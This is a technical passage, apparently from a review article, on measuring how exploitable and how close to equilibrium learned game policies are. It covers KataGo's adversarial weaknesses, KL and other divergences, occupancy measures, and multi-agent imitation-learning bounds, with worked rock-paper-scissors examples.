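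The defences did make attacks take more compute, and defending against an adversary that doesn't change takes little. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other board features in too many ways for training examples to cover. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, which AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says give significantly stronger analysis. That doesn't show that they are harder to exploit, since the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness as the older networks.

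### Does the worst opponent matter?

A policy's users may never meet its worst opponent. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo loses little from its trouble with rings. Exploitability also doesn't depend on how common the damaging opponent is. Suppose a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. One policy averages −0.1 per game against everybody, while another draws with everybody except one eccentric player, who always beats it. The second policy is ten times as exploitable, but most users would prefer it.

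This argument is much weaker when opponents can study the policy and profit from beating it. Once the ring attack had been found, which took thousands of GPU-days, a good player could copy it from some game records. Other people have since used it against several other leading Go programs. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against them. The share of opponents who know a weakness before it is published is therefore a poor predictor of the share who will know it later. Poachers who watch a ranger's patrols have the same incentive to adapt.

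How much a weakness matters depends partly on how hard it is to find and use, so Wang and colleagues report the compute used for training and search alongside win rates. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust policy: it shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of compute, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. An evaluator can apply the second standard by plotting the opponent's win rate against its training compute. For example, after 500 GPU-days, the separate adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits against KataGo as it stood after the nine rounds.

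## KL divergence and other distances between policies

An evaluator can also compare the learned policy with the reference policy by measuring the distance between their action probabilities in the same states. This distance detects frequency mistakes, which do not lower the policy's expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent, and computing it does not require searching for a best response. Its main weakness is that it ignores how much each action is worth.

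### KL divergence in one state

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p and q are two policies' action probabilities in one state, the divergence from p to q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Each term in the KL divergence compares the two policies' probabilities for one action and weights the comparison by how often p takes that action. Actions that p never takes contribute zero. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical in that state. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

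In rock-paper-scissors, the KL divergence from the 40–30–30 policy to the equilibrium is 0.4 ln 1.2 + 0.6 ln 0.9, or about 0.0097 nats. From "always rock" to the equilibrium, it is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

These figures measure how quickly someone watching the throws can tell which policy produced them. If the player always throws rock, each throw triples the odds in favour of "always rock" over the equilibrium, which adds ln 3 to the log odds. If the player uses 40–30–30, the odds in favour of that policy over the equilibrium rise by only about 1% per throw, so a hundred throws typically move them from even to about 2.6 to 1.

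For continuous actions, such as steering angles, a common model is a bell curve around a mean action. If both policies have the same fixed spread σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², summed over the dimensions of the action. In one dimension, a difference of 0.1 between the means gives 0.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 50 nats if σ is 0.01. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this form to compare an altered network with the original.

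### Why the direction matters

The KL divergence from the equilibrium to 40–30–30 is 0.0095, almost the same as in the other direction. The divergence from the equilibrium to "always rock" is infinite, because the equilibrium sometimes throws paper and "always rock" never does.

The divergence from the learned policy to the reference is large when the learned policy takes actions that the reference rarely takes, and the divergence in the other direction is large when the learned policy leaves out actions that the reference uses. In the game with the well, equilibrium players never throw rock. For a policy that chooses all four throws equally often, the divergence is infinite in the first direction and 0.29 in the second, and the policy loses 0.083 points per round to an equilibrium player. For "always paper", the divergence is 1.10 in the first direction and infinite in the second, and the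 policy loses nothing to an equilibrium player.

More generally, if the divergence from the learned policy to an exact equilibrium policy is finite, then in the states compared the learned policy uses only actions that the equilibrium policy plays with positive probability. If this holds in every state that arises in play against the equilibrium policy, the head-to-head loss is zero, however large the divergence. This rule is of little use when the reference is a neural network, because such a network usually gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite for any learned policy.

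Papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they use. *DNQ* (2026) trains policies by minimising the divergence from an equilibrium target to the learned policy, while *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) measures it from the learned strategy to the equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan don't give the direction when they describe their experiments. Writers also disagree about which direction "from p to q" means, so a paper should print the formula.

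The direction of the KL divergence often matters less in training than in evaluation. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) compared the two directions as training targets and found no significant difference in small test problems with discrete actions. A policy that can represent any mix of actions can bring the divergence to zero in both directions. The study did find differences with continuous actions, since a single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks.

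### Zero probabilities and small samples

Evaluators often avoid infinite values by smoothing the policy, which means mixing in a little random play. If "always rock" plays at random 1% of the time, the divergence from the equilibrium to it falls from infinity to 2.7. With 0.01% random play it is 5.8, and with one random throw in a million it is 8.8. The result mostly reflects the amount of smoothing, so it means little unless the paper states that amount. Illegal moves need different treatment, and *DNQ* masks them out so that the learned policy can't give them any probability and they add nothing to the divergence.

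An evaluator who can read both policies' probabilities can compute the divergence in any given state exactly. If one policy is available only as a record of actions, the evaluator has to estimate the divergence, and estimates based on action counts are too high on average. For example, if a demonstrator plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, the true divergence from equilibrium is zero, but an estimate from ten throws will average about 0.1. That is ten times the divergence of a 40–30–30 split, the closest to equal thirds that ten throws can produce.

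Another method is to sample actions from p and average the logarithm of p(a)/q(a). This estimate is correct on average but noisy. For 40–30–30, each throw contributes either 0.18 or −0.11, and the average is 0.0097. Reducing the standard error to 10% of that average takes about 21,000 throws. *BRAC+* (2021) avoids this sampling by calculating an upper bound on the divergence.

A small divergence after training is weak evidence of learning if the policy started close to the reference. Shi and colleagues tested several learning methods on versions of rock-paper-scissors with 3, 100 and 1,000 actions. In the largest game, their own method started about 0.0112 from equilibrium and finished at 0.0108, while a method called DPG stayed at 0.0140. A third method, PSRO, went from about 0.013 to 0.001 on average. Even the starting divergences were small compared with the 6.9 that a policy with a single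 action would get if the equilibrium mixes all 1,000 actions equally. An evaluator should therefore report the divergence before training too.

### Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Some other distances are always finite and are the same in both directions. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. Total variation is half the L1 distance, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each policy to the average of the two policies. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

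| Distance from the equilibrium | 40–30–30 | Always rock |
|---|---|---|
| KL, learned policy to equilibrium | 0.0097 | 1.10 |
| KL, equilibrium to learned policy | 0.0095 | infinite |
| L1 distance | 0.133 | 1.333 |
| Total variation | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0024 | 0.32 |

Total variation is the natural choice when the evaluator wants to bound the difference between two policies' scores. If the payoffs in a one-step game span a range R, the policies' expected payoffs against the same opponent can differ by at most R times the total variation between them. Jensen–Shannon divergence is useful when the two policies may have no actions in common, since KL divergence would then be infinite.

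Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For 40–30–30, the limit is 0.070 and the actual total variation is 0.067. For "always rock", they are 0.74 and 0.67. The inequality gives no information at 2 nats or more, because total variation cannot exceed 1. Another inequality, in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), implies that total variation is at most 1 − ½ exp(−D_KL). At 3 nats this limit is 0.975, which is weak but still shows that the two policies overlap.

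Both inequalities also limit how reliably anyone can tell from a record which of two policies produced it. The KL divergence between records of n independent throws is n times the divergence for one throw. For 40–30–30 and the equilibrium, the divergence over ten throws is 0.097, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation between the records is at most 0.22. For any rule that decides which policy produced the ten throws, the two error probabilities therefore add up to at least 0.78, compared with 1 for blind guessing. With 300 throws, Pinsker's inequality gives no limit, but the exponential inequality shows that the error probabilities still add up to at least 0.027.

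### The choice of states

To compare policies over a whole Markov game, the evaluator averages the divergences in different states:

$$\bar D=\sum_s d(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here π̂ is the learned policy, π* is the reference policy, and the weights d(s) add up to 1. The weights determine which errors count.

Wang and Klabjan use 64 random states, which are easy to sample, but play may never reach most of the states in a game. Suppose a game has 1,000 states and only ten occur in play. The learned policy always throws rock in those ten and matches the equilibrium everywhere else. The average KL divergence over all states is 0.011, about the same as for 40–30–30, although the policy is wrong in every state that play reaches. A random sample of 64 states would miss all ten about half the time.

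States from the reference policy's play, or from a demonstrator's record, avoid this problem but leave out situations that arise only because the learned policy has made a mistake. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found an extreme case when comparing several learned policies for a robot arm that had to pick up a ball. The policy with the lowest average action error on recorded demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position, a failure that could not show up in the demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved. Removing the idle time at the start of the training demonstrations raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the measured error became slightly worse.

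Averaging over the states that the learned policy visits would have included the motionless arm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the divergence between two policies this way. This average can miss what the learned policy would do in situations it avoids. Suppose a game begins with a choice between two rooms, followed by 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The reference policy chooses each room half the time and always plays the equilibrium. The learned policy always chooses the east room and plays the equilibrium there, but would always throw rock in the west room. The average divergence from the learned policy to the reference is 0.014 over the states the learned policy visits, and 0.55 over the states the reference visits. If the rules change and players have to start in the west room, the second average gives a better warning of how far the learned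 policy will depart from the equilibrium.

In a game, the states also depend on the other players, so the learned policy may reach quite different states against a reference opponent, a copy of itself and the opponent that exploits it most. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) separates the first two of these cases in games with very large populations. Either a single player uses the learned policy while everybody else plays like the demonstrators, or the whole population adopts it.

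Comparing the probabilities of complete games determines how to weight each state. The probability of a particular course of play is the product of its action and transition probabilities. If only one player's policy differs between the two cases, all the other factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The KL divergence between complete games is then the sum of that player's divergences at each step, averaged over the states visited under the first policy. Reversing the direction of the divergence changes both the states averaged over and the formula in each state.

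The evaluator can estimate both directions of the KL divergence from games played with one policy, by giving more weight to games that the other policy would have been more likely to produce. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives such formulas. The weights vary widely when games are long. If the recorded games come from the equilibrium and the other policy plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, every rock multiplies the weight by 1.2 and every other throw multiplies it by 0.9. After 50 rounds the weight can range from 0.005 to 9,100, so a few games may dominate the estimate.

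### Comparing where the policies lead

Small differences in action can add up to large differences in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy sets insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two had similar action probabilities, but over time its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

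An occupancy measure captures this drift by recording how often play visits each state, or each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. Multiplied by 1 − γ, these frequencies add up to 1. The policy's expected score is the average reward under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same occupancy measure over states and actions get the same score under any reward function. Wang, Hsieh and Peng (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the scores differ by at most R/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the occupancy measures. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of 0.05, the scores differ by at most 0.5, out of a maximum of 10.

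Limits based on action probabilities are looser. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr measure each player's L1 distance from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrators visit. If the largest of these distances is ε and rewards lie between −1 and 1, each player's score is at most nε/(1 − γ)² below the demonstrator's, where n is the number of players. For two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 2. The 1 − γ term is squared because an early mistake can affect every later step.

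The occupancy measure needs to include actions. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which the demonstrators and a learned pair of policies visit every state equally often. The demonstrators earn 2/3 per step on average, while the learned policies lose 1, because they use different actions to move between the states. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a simpler case, the next state is the same whatever the players throw, so all policies have identical occupancy measures over states. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves more generally that similar policies must visit similar states, but policies that visit the same states need not be similar.

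Occupancy measures are harder to compute than action probabilities in large games. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and estimate the distance from its output. They trained policies on a flawed reward and used several distances to keep them close to a reference policy. In the insulin simulation, the reference policy scored about −72,600 under the true reward. Penalizing the KL divergence between action probabilities did not improve on this, scoring about −73,400, while penalizing the KL divergence between occupancy measures raised the score to about −48,900. The two divergences are the same in a one-step game, where the starting state is the only state.

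### Teams and whole interactions

When one policy controls several players, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of their joint actions or compare each player separately. In Wang and Klabjan's chasing game, two teammates have five moves each, which makes 25 joint actions. If the teammates choose independently under both policies, the joint divergence is the sum of the players' separate divergences. If they coordinate, an evaluator who compares each player separately can miss the difference between the policies entirely.

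Suppose two defenders should cover opposite sides of a field. Under the reference policy, they choose left–right half the time and right–left half the time. Under the learned policy, each independently picks a side with equal probability. Each defender goes left half the time under both policies, so the KL divergence for each defender taken separately is zero. But under the learned policy, both defenders go to the same side in half of all rounds. The KL divergence between the joint policies is ln 2, or about 0.69, from the reference to the learned policy, and infinite in the other direction.

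Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, designed CoDAIL, an imitation method for players whose actions depend on one another. Each player learns to predict the others' actions and uses that prediction to choose its own. To evaluate the method, Liu and colleagues recorded the positions of the learned players and the demonstrators over 100 episodes. They used kernel density estimation to turn each set of positions into a density, then calculated the KL divergence between the two densities. They also measured the reward gap, the absolute difference between the learned players' reward and the demonstrators'.

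The table covers two of the paper's four tasks. In the communication task, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to visit. In keep-away, one player tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL are earlier imitation methods, and NC-DAIL is CoDAIL without the predictions.

| Method | Communication: reward gap | Communication: KL of positions | Keep-away: reward gap | Keep-away: KL of positions |
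|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDAIL | 0.63 | 6.4 | 0.27 | 3.1 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.64 | 34.7 | 1.96 | 51.7 |
| NC-DAIL | 0.69 | 38.0 | 1.81 | 46.6 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.78 | 35.5 | 12.27 | 69.1 |
| Random play | 186.0 | 217.5 | 28.27 | 191.3 |

In the communication task, the four methods' reward gaps are too similar to rank, but the positions of CoDAIL's agents are much closer to the demonstrators'. Liu and colleagues conclude that different policies can earn similar rewards through very different interactions, so reward alone is a poor measure of imitation.

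The ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the divergences. A divergence of 35 nats means that one density is typically about 10¹⁵ times the other. This can happen only where one of them is almost zero, and there the result depends heavily on the width of the humps. The divergences also come from a single random seed. The figures for keep-away pool all the players' positions, so two players who exactly swapped places would appear to match the demonstrators. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the average of the players' separate divergences, which is 5.7 for CoDAIL in keep-away.

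Wang, Hsieh and Peng adapted two of these tasks in 2025 so that players take turns, and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distances between players instead of their positions. This tests the interaction more directly, because a distance depends on both players. In keep-away, an adapted version of CoDAIL had a smaller total reward gap than their own method, LSDN (3.69 against 6.06), but a larger divergence (0.12 against 0.03). The better method there depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the demonstrators' scores or their behaviour. In predator-prey, where one player chases another, LSDN did better on both measures.

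### When only recorded moves are available

Evaluators who have a record of the demonstrators' moves, but not the probabilities behind them, often use cross-entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where a_i is the move recorded in state s_i. On average, this equals the demonstrator's own unpredictability plus the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the learned policy. The first part is the same for every learned policy, so cross-entropy ranks policies as that divergence would. If the demonstrator plays each throw a third of the time, the equilibrium policy has an expected cross-entropy of 1.099, and 40–30–30 has 1.108. "Always rock" has an infinite cross-entropy as soon as the record includes another throw. A perfect score is 1.099 here, but with real demonstrators the evaluator rarely knows the lowest possible value.

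The share of moves matched is easier to understand, and it suits games such as chess, which often have one best move. It works badly when players randomize. If a demonstrator throws rock 40% of the time and the other two throws 30% each, a policy that always throws rock matches 40% of the moves, while an exact copy of the demonstrator's policy, drawing its throws independently, matches only 34%.

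A policy can perform better even though it fits recorded moves less well. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), agents followed instructions in a simulated playroom. Agents that also trained by interacting with their surroundings did better at the tasks than pure imitators, but gave lower probabilities to recorded human movements. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robots and found that performance kept improving long after the error on new demonstrations started to rise.

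Part of the disagreement comes from what the error measures. Park and Levine trained their robots to reconstruct demonstrated actions from noise, and the error that rose was the error on this task. The error of the actions the policy produced followed performance more closely, though it levelled off while performance was still improving. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) found a similar contrast on real robots, where the error of the produced actions predicted success but the training objective's value on new demonstrations did not. Cowling's results are a reason not to rely on either measure. When Cowling compared different kinds of policy, those with lower action error tended to succeed less often, partly because some of them never started moving.

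### When distance and score disagree

Two policies can have infinite KL divergence and still play equally well. Suppose actions A and B have the same rewards and lead to the same next states. The reference policy always chooses A and the learned policy always chooses B. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the total variation distance is 1, but the policies get the same score against every opponent.

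Actions with identical effects are common in games on a grid. In the chasing game, a player who moves into a wall stays put, so in a corner two of the four moves have the same effect as standing still. The evaluator can correct for this by adding up the probabilities of these actions before comparing the policies. This is harder when two routes to the same square take equally long, because the policies then pass through different states.

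The opposite case, a small divergence with a large loss, is more dangerous. Suppose the reference always takes a safe action worth 0, and the learned policy takes it 99% of the time but otherwise takes an action worth −1,000. The divergence from the reference to the learned policy is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, roughly the same as for 40–30–30 in rock-paper-scissors, but the expected loss is 10. If the bad action is ten times rarer and loses ten times as much, the divergence falls to about 0.001 and the expected loss is still 10.

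The KL divergence in the other direction, from the learned policy to the reference, is infinite here, but only because the reference never takes the bad action. If the reference is instead a neural network that gives the bad action a probability of 0.01%, the divergence is only 0.036, and the learned policy still scores 9.9 less than the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove a general result for rewards. If extreme rewards are not too rare under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence to the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. The same argument applies to costs. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy takes actions that the reference rarely takes. It is 0.98 in this example, but like the KL divergence, it does not depend on the cost of the action.

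If the evaluator knows that costs can't exceed 1,000, total variation gives a useful limit on the expected loss. In the original example, the total variation is 0.01, so the expected loss is at most 10, which is also its actual value. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL divergence of 0.01 gives a looser upper limit of 71.

An evaluator who knows the true reward can also multiply each difference in probability by the action's value. This gives 0 for the interchangeable actions and 10 for the one that loses reward. In a longer game, the evaluator can use the equilibrium values Q* and sum the results over the states that arise in play against the reference, which gives the head-to-head loss.

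## When closeness to an equilibrium limits exploitability

In a one-round zero-sum game, a policy close to an equilibrium policy is always hard to exploit. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, its exploitability can't exceed the L1 distance between the two policies. For example, a rock-paper-scissors policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is 0.133 from the equilibrium of equal probabilities, and its exploitability is 0.1. Exploitability is harder to judge in games with many steps, because researchers usually measure the distance in states that the demonstrators visit, and an opponent can steer the game into other states.

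### The value gap and exploitability

Researchers usually judge imitation learning by the value gap, which is how far players' scores fall below the demonstrators' when everyone follows the learned policies. The value gap doesn't measure how much a player could gain by deviating. Suppose two players learn rock-paper-scissors from equilibrium players, but both end up always throwing rock. They draw every game and score 0, which was also the demonstrators' average, so the value gap is zero. Either player could still gain 1 by switching to paper.

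Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, illustrate the difference with a navigation app that learns from an earlier version which routes to recommend. If every driver obeys the app, the value gap is a fair measure. If drivers can ignore it, the developer also needs to know whether any driver would gain by taking another route. That gain splits into three parts:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\hat\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\hat\pi}=\big(V_i^{\pi_i',\hat\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi_i',\pi^E_{-i}}\big)+\big(V_i^{\pi_i',\pi^E_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi^E}\big)+\big(V_i^{\pi^E}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

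Here π̂ is the learned policies, πᴱ is the demonstrators' policies and π′ᵢ is the policy that player i switches to. The last bracket is player i's value gap. The middle bracket is never positive if the demonstrators play an equilibrium, because no player gains by deviating from one. If the value gap is small and the total gain is large, the gain must come from the first bracket, which is how much better the deviating player does against the learned policies than against the demonstrators. This difference depends on how the demonstrators would have responded to the deviation, and a record of their normal play may contain no examples of such responses.

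With a single decision-maker, there are no other players to copy, so the first bracket is zero. A small value gap is then enough of a guarantee, which is why the problem doesn't arise in ordinary imitation learning.

### A perfect copy that is not an equilibrium

Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which two players share every reward. In the starting state, both demonstrators choose action 1, which leads to a path where the reward is always 0. If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the game moves to a junction. If player 1 then chooses action 2 and player 2 chooses action 1, they reach a second path, where the reward is 1 at every step. But both demonstrators would choose action 3 at the junction, so player 1 couldn't reach the second path by deviating alone, and their policies are an equilibrium.

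The learned policies match the demonstrators' in every state the demonstrators visit, but at the junction both learned policies would choose action 1. The value gap is zero, and so is any distance between policies or occupancy measures that the evaluator computes from the demonstrators' play. Yet player 1 can now gain H − 2 by choosing action 2 twice, which is 98 points in a game of 100 steps. With endless play and γ = 0.9, the gain would be 8.1 out of a possible 10. A longer record of play would not reveal this, because the demonstrators never visit the junction.

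Since the players share the reward, player 2 also gains from the deviation. The example therefore proves that the learned policies are not an equilibrium, but not that anyone would be worse off for using them. In a zero-sum game, the copied player loses exactly what the opponent gains from the same kind of ignorance.

### What exact matching guarantees

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault and colleagues show that matching the demonstrators' states and actions exactly is enough if the demonstrators visit every state. Dividing the frequency of a state–action pair by the frequency of the state gives the probability of the action, so policies that produce the same frequencies must be identical in every visited state. The learned policies are then the demonstrators' equilibrium. An experimenter can get demonstrators to visit every state of a small game by starting play from random states,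 but in a game like Go they will never see more than a tiny fraction of the positions.

Matching only the states isn't enough, even if the demonstrators visit all of them. In the three-state cooperative game described earlier, the learned pair visits the states as often as the demonstrators do but earns −1 per step instead of 2/3. The demonstrators both choose action 1 everywhere, whereas player 2 in the learned pair always chooses action 2. If player 2 switches to action 1, the pair plays exactly as the demonstrators did, so player 2 gains 2/3 − (−1) = 5/3 per step. The Nash gap is therefore at least

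$$\frac{5/3}{1-\gamma},$$

or 16.7 when γ = 0.9, where no gap can exceed 20.

An evaluator would notice this failure without looking for deviations, because the value gap is just as large. Failures in unvisited states are harder to detect. Bergerault and colleagues adapt Tang and colleagues' game to endless play and confirm that the Nash gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) even when the learned policies match both states and actions exactly.

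### Approximate copies

Real copies contain errors. As before, let ε be the largest of the players' average L1 distances from their demonstrators. The value gap is then at most nε/(1 − γ)² for n players. A player with an error of 0.01 departs from the demonstrator's choice about once in 200 decisions. For two players and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 out of a possible 20 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, it is 200 out of a possible 200, which gives no information, and ε would have to fall to 0.001 to bring the bound down to a tenth of the maximum.

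No formula of this kind can limit exploitability in every game, because ε is zero in the game with the junction. Bergerault and colleagues do find one for demonstrators who play dominant strategies, meaning that each demonstrator's policy is a best response whatever the others do. An example is bidding an item's true worth in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In such games,

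$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof works because the most profitable deviation is always a switch to the demonstrator's own policy. The Nash gap is then the difference between the score with one demonstrator among copies and the score with only copies. Both scores are close to that of the demonstrators playing together, because only errors in states the demonstrators visit matter. For two players with ε = 0.01, the limit on the gap is 4 at γ = 0.9 and 400 at γ = 0.99, which is too large to be useful.

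Few competitive games have dominant strategies, because the best throw or bet usually depends on what the opponent does. Bergerault and colleagues therefore generalise the limit to (2nε + δ)/(1 − γ)², where δ is the greatest possible distance between a player's best response and the demonstrator's policy when the other players' policies are off by at most ε. δ is 0 for dominant strategies and can't exceed 2.

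This version works badly when equilibrium players mix their actions. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" is a best response to the equilibrium policy, and its L1 distance from that policy is 1.33. δ is therefore at least 1.33 however small ε is. The limit stays above 1.33 even for an exact copy of the equilibrium policy, which nobody can exploit.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the generalised limit on a game of tag on a 2 × 3 grid with γ = 0.8. They made imperfect copies of an equilibrium by adding noise to it, and δ and the Nash gap both tended to rise with the noise. A larger bonus for randomness kept the best responses closer to the demonstrators' policies, though that doesn't necessarily make the copies less exploitable. The limit holds in this game but is loose. It equals 25 × (4ε + δ), and no gap can exceed 10, so it is informative only when 4ε + δ is below 0.4.

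An evaluator who knows the true reward can compute a best response to the learned policy directly, and so has little need for these limits. They matter more to people who have only a record of play. Converting a matching error into an exploitability figure is not easy, even for someone who knows the game completely. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard, or roughly, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

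### Why the record has to cover the exploiter's states

Closeness to the demonstrator's equilibrium policy limits exploitability if the evaluator measures it in the states that arise when the demonstrator plays the opponent that best exploits the learned policy. In a zero-sum game with rewards between −1 and 1, let D be the average L1 distance between the two policies over those states. The learned policy's exploitability is then at most D/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This follows from a step in the analysis by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Equilibria from Data*.

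The record gives the distance in states the demonstrators reached, not in those an exploiting opponent brings about. Freihaut and colleagues relate the two with a coverage coefficient C, based on the largest ratio between how often a state occurs in play with the exploiter and how often it occurs in the demonstrators' play. If a state takes up 0.1% of the demonstrators' play and 50% of play with the exploiter, the ratio is 500, and errors in that state count 500 times as much as the record suggests.

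For a policy that copies the action frequencies in N recorded games, the limit on exploitability is proportional to C/√N. If C is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many games. If the exploiter can reach a state that never occurs in the demonstrators' play, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

No algorithm that learns from a fixed record can avoid this problem in every game. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any such algorithm, there is a zero-sum game with infinite C in which the exploitabilities of the two learned policies add up to at least 1/(1 − γ) on average, even if the algorithm has unlimited data and knows the transition rules. Knowing the rules would help in the game with the junction, because the learner could choose an action there that leads back to familiar states. In the game used in the proof, every pair of actions at the critical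 state leads somewhere different, so the learner can't tell from the rules which choice is safe.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025), a follow-up by much the same group, shows that the record can't leave out states that only a foolish opponent would enter. In the paper's example, player 2 starts by choosing between a state where nobody scores and a coin-matching game that is worth 1 to player 1. In equilibrium, player 2 always chooses the first, so the record contains no play from the coin-matching game.

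A simpler version shows the danger. Suppose that in the second state player 1 has one action that earns 1 and another that loses 3, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 loses a point by entering this state against the demonstrator, who takes the good action. A copy with no data from the state might choose at random, which loses 1 on average, so player 2 gains a point on average by entering. The paper uses two slightly different coin-matching games so that no single guess is right in both. The adversary that beat KataGo is similarly weak against sound play, and human amateurs can beat it.

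### Asking the demonstrators

The alternative to a fixed record is to ask the demonstrators what they would do in states they don't normally visit. Tang and colleagues propose an algorithm called BLADES, which plays out every possible deviation from the current learned policies and collects the demonstrators' choices in the states those deviations reach. A second algorithm, MALICE, uses only the existing record and gives more weight to states that deviations would make common, so it works only if the demonstrators visit every state. Both have a guarantee on exploitability, but both must loop over all deviations. In a game with 72 states and four actions, one player has about 2 × 10⁴³ deterministic policies to deviate to.

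Freihaut and colleagues avoid the loop with two other algorithms. One, MAIL-BRO, computes a best response to each current learned policy, plays that response against the policy, queries the demonstrator for an action in a state reached during play, and shifts the learned policy towards that action. Computing best responses normally requires knowing the true reward.

MURMAIL replaces the best response with an opponent that looks for disagreement. The opponent's reward in each state is the squared distance between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the learned policy's. The algorithm doesn't know the demonstrator's probabilities, but two sampled answers, A and A′, give an estimate that is correct on average:

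$$\mathbf 1[A=A']-2\hat\pi(A\mid s)+\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s)^2.$$

If the demonstrator plays each throw a third of the time and the learned policy always throws rock, the estimate averages 1/3 − 2/3 + 1 = 2/3, which is the true squared distance. The opponent learns to reach states where the policies differ like this, and the algorithm uses those states to choose its next queries.

Halving the permitted exploitability multiplies the number of questions needed for the guarantee by 16 for MAIL-BRO and by 256 for MURMAIL. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* reduces the factor to 4, the best possible, with an algorithm called MAIL-WARM. MAIL-WARM first learns how to reach each state at each step against a demonstrator, then uses those exploratory policies to collect the demonstrator's actions, and finally copies the actions in the ordinary way. These factors are for the worst case, and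 real games may need far fewer questions.

Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL against simple copying in the game from their impossibility proof. They varied the coverage coefficient from about 2 to infinity by mixing the game's two equilibria in different proportions. Copying failed completely when the coefficient was infinite, while MURMAIL still reduced exploitability. Copying needed less data than MURMAIL when the coefficient was small.

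The follow-up paper compared the methods in a race on a 3 × 3 grid, where the first player to reach a corner gets 1 and the other gets −1. With copying, exploitability levelled off at a substantial value, however much data was used. Demonstrations from a mixture of several equilibria covered more states and lowered this plateau but didn't eliminate it. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both kept improving with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer.

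### Generalising to states outside the record

All these results treat each state as unrelated to every other, so the record gives no information about states missing from it. People and neural networks, however, generalize from one state to another. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to linear Markov games. In these games, a player's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state, averaged over the other player's equilibrium behaviour, are linear functions of d known features of the state and action.

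The coverage coefficient then compares features instead of states. If an exploiter reaches an unfamiliar state whose features resemble those of recorded states, the record still contains useful evidence about it. The feature coefficient is never larger than the state coefficient and can be finite when the state coefficient is infinite. But features can be too coarse. If every state and action had the same single feature, the coefficient would take its lowest value, 1, but the features could describe only a game in which actions make no difference.

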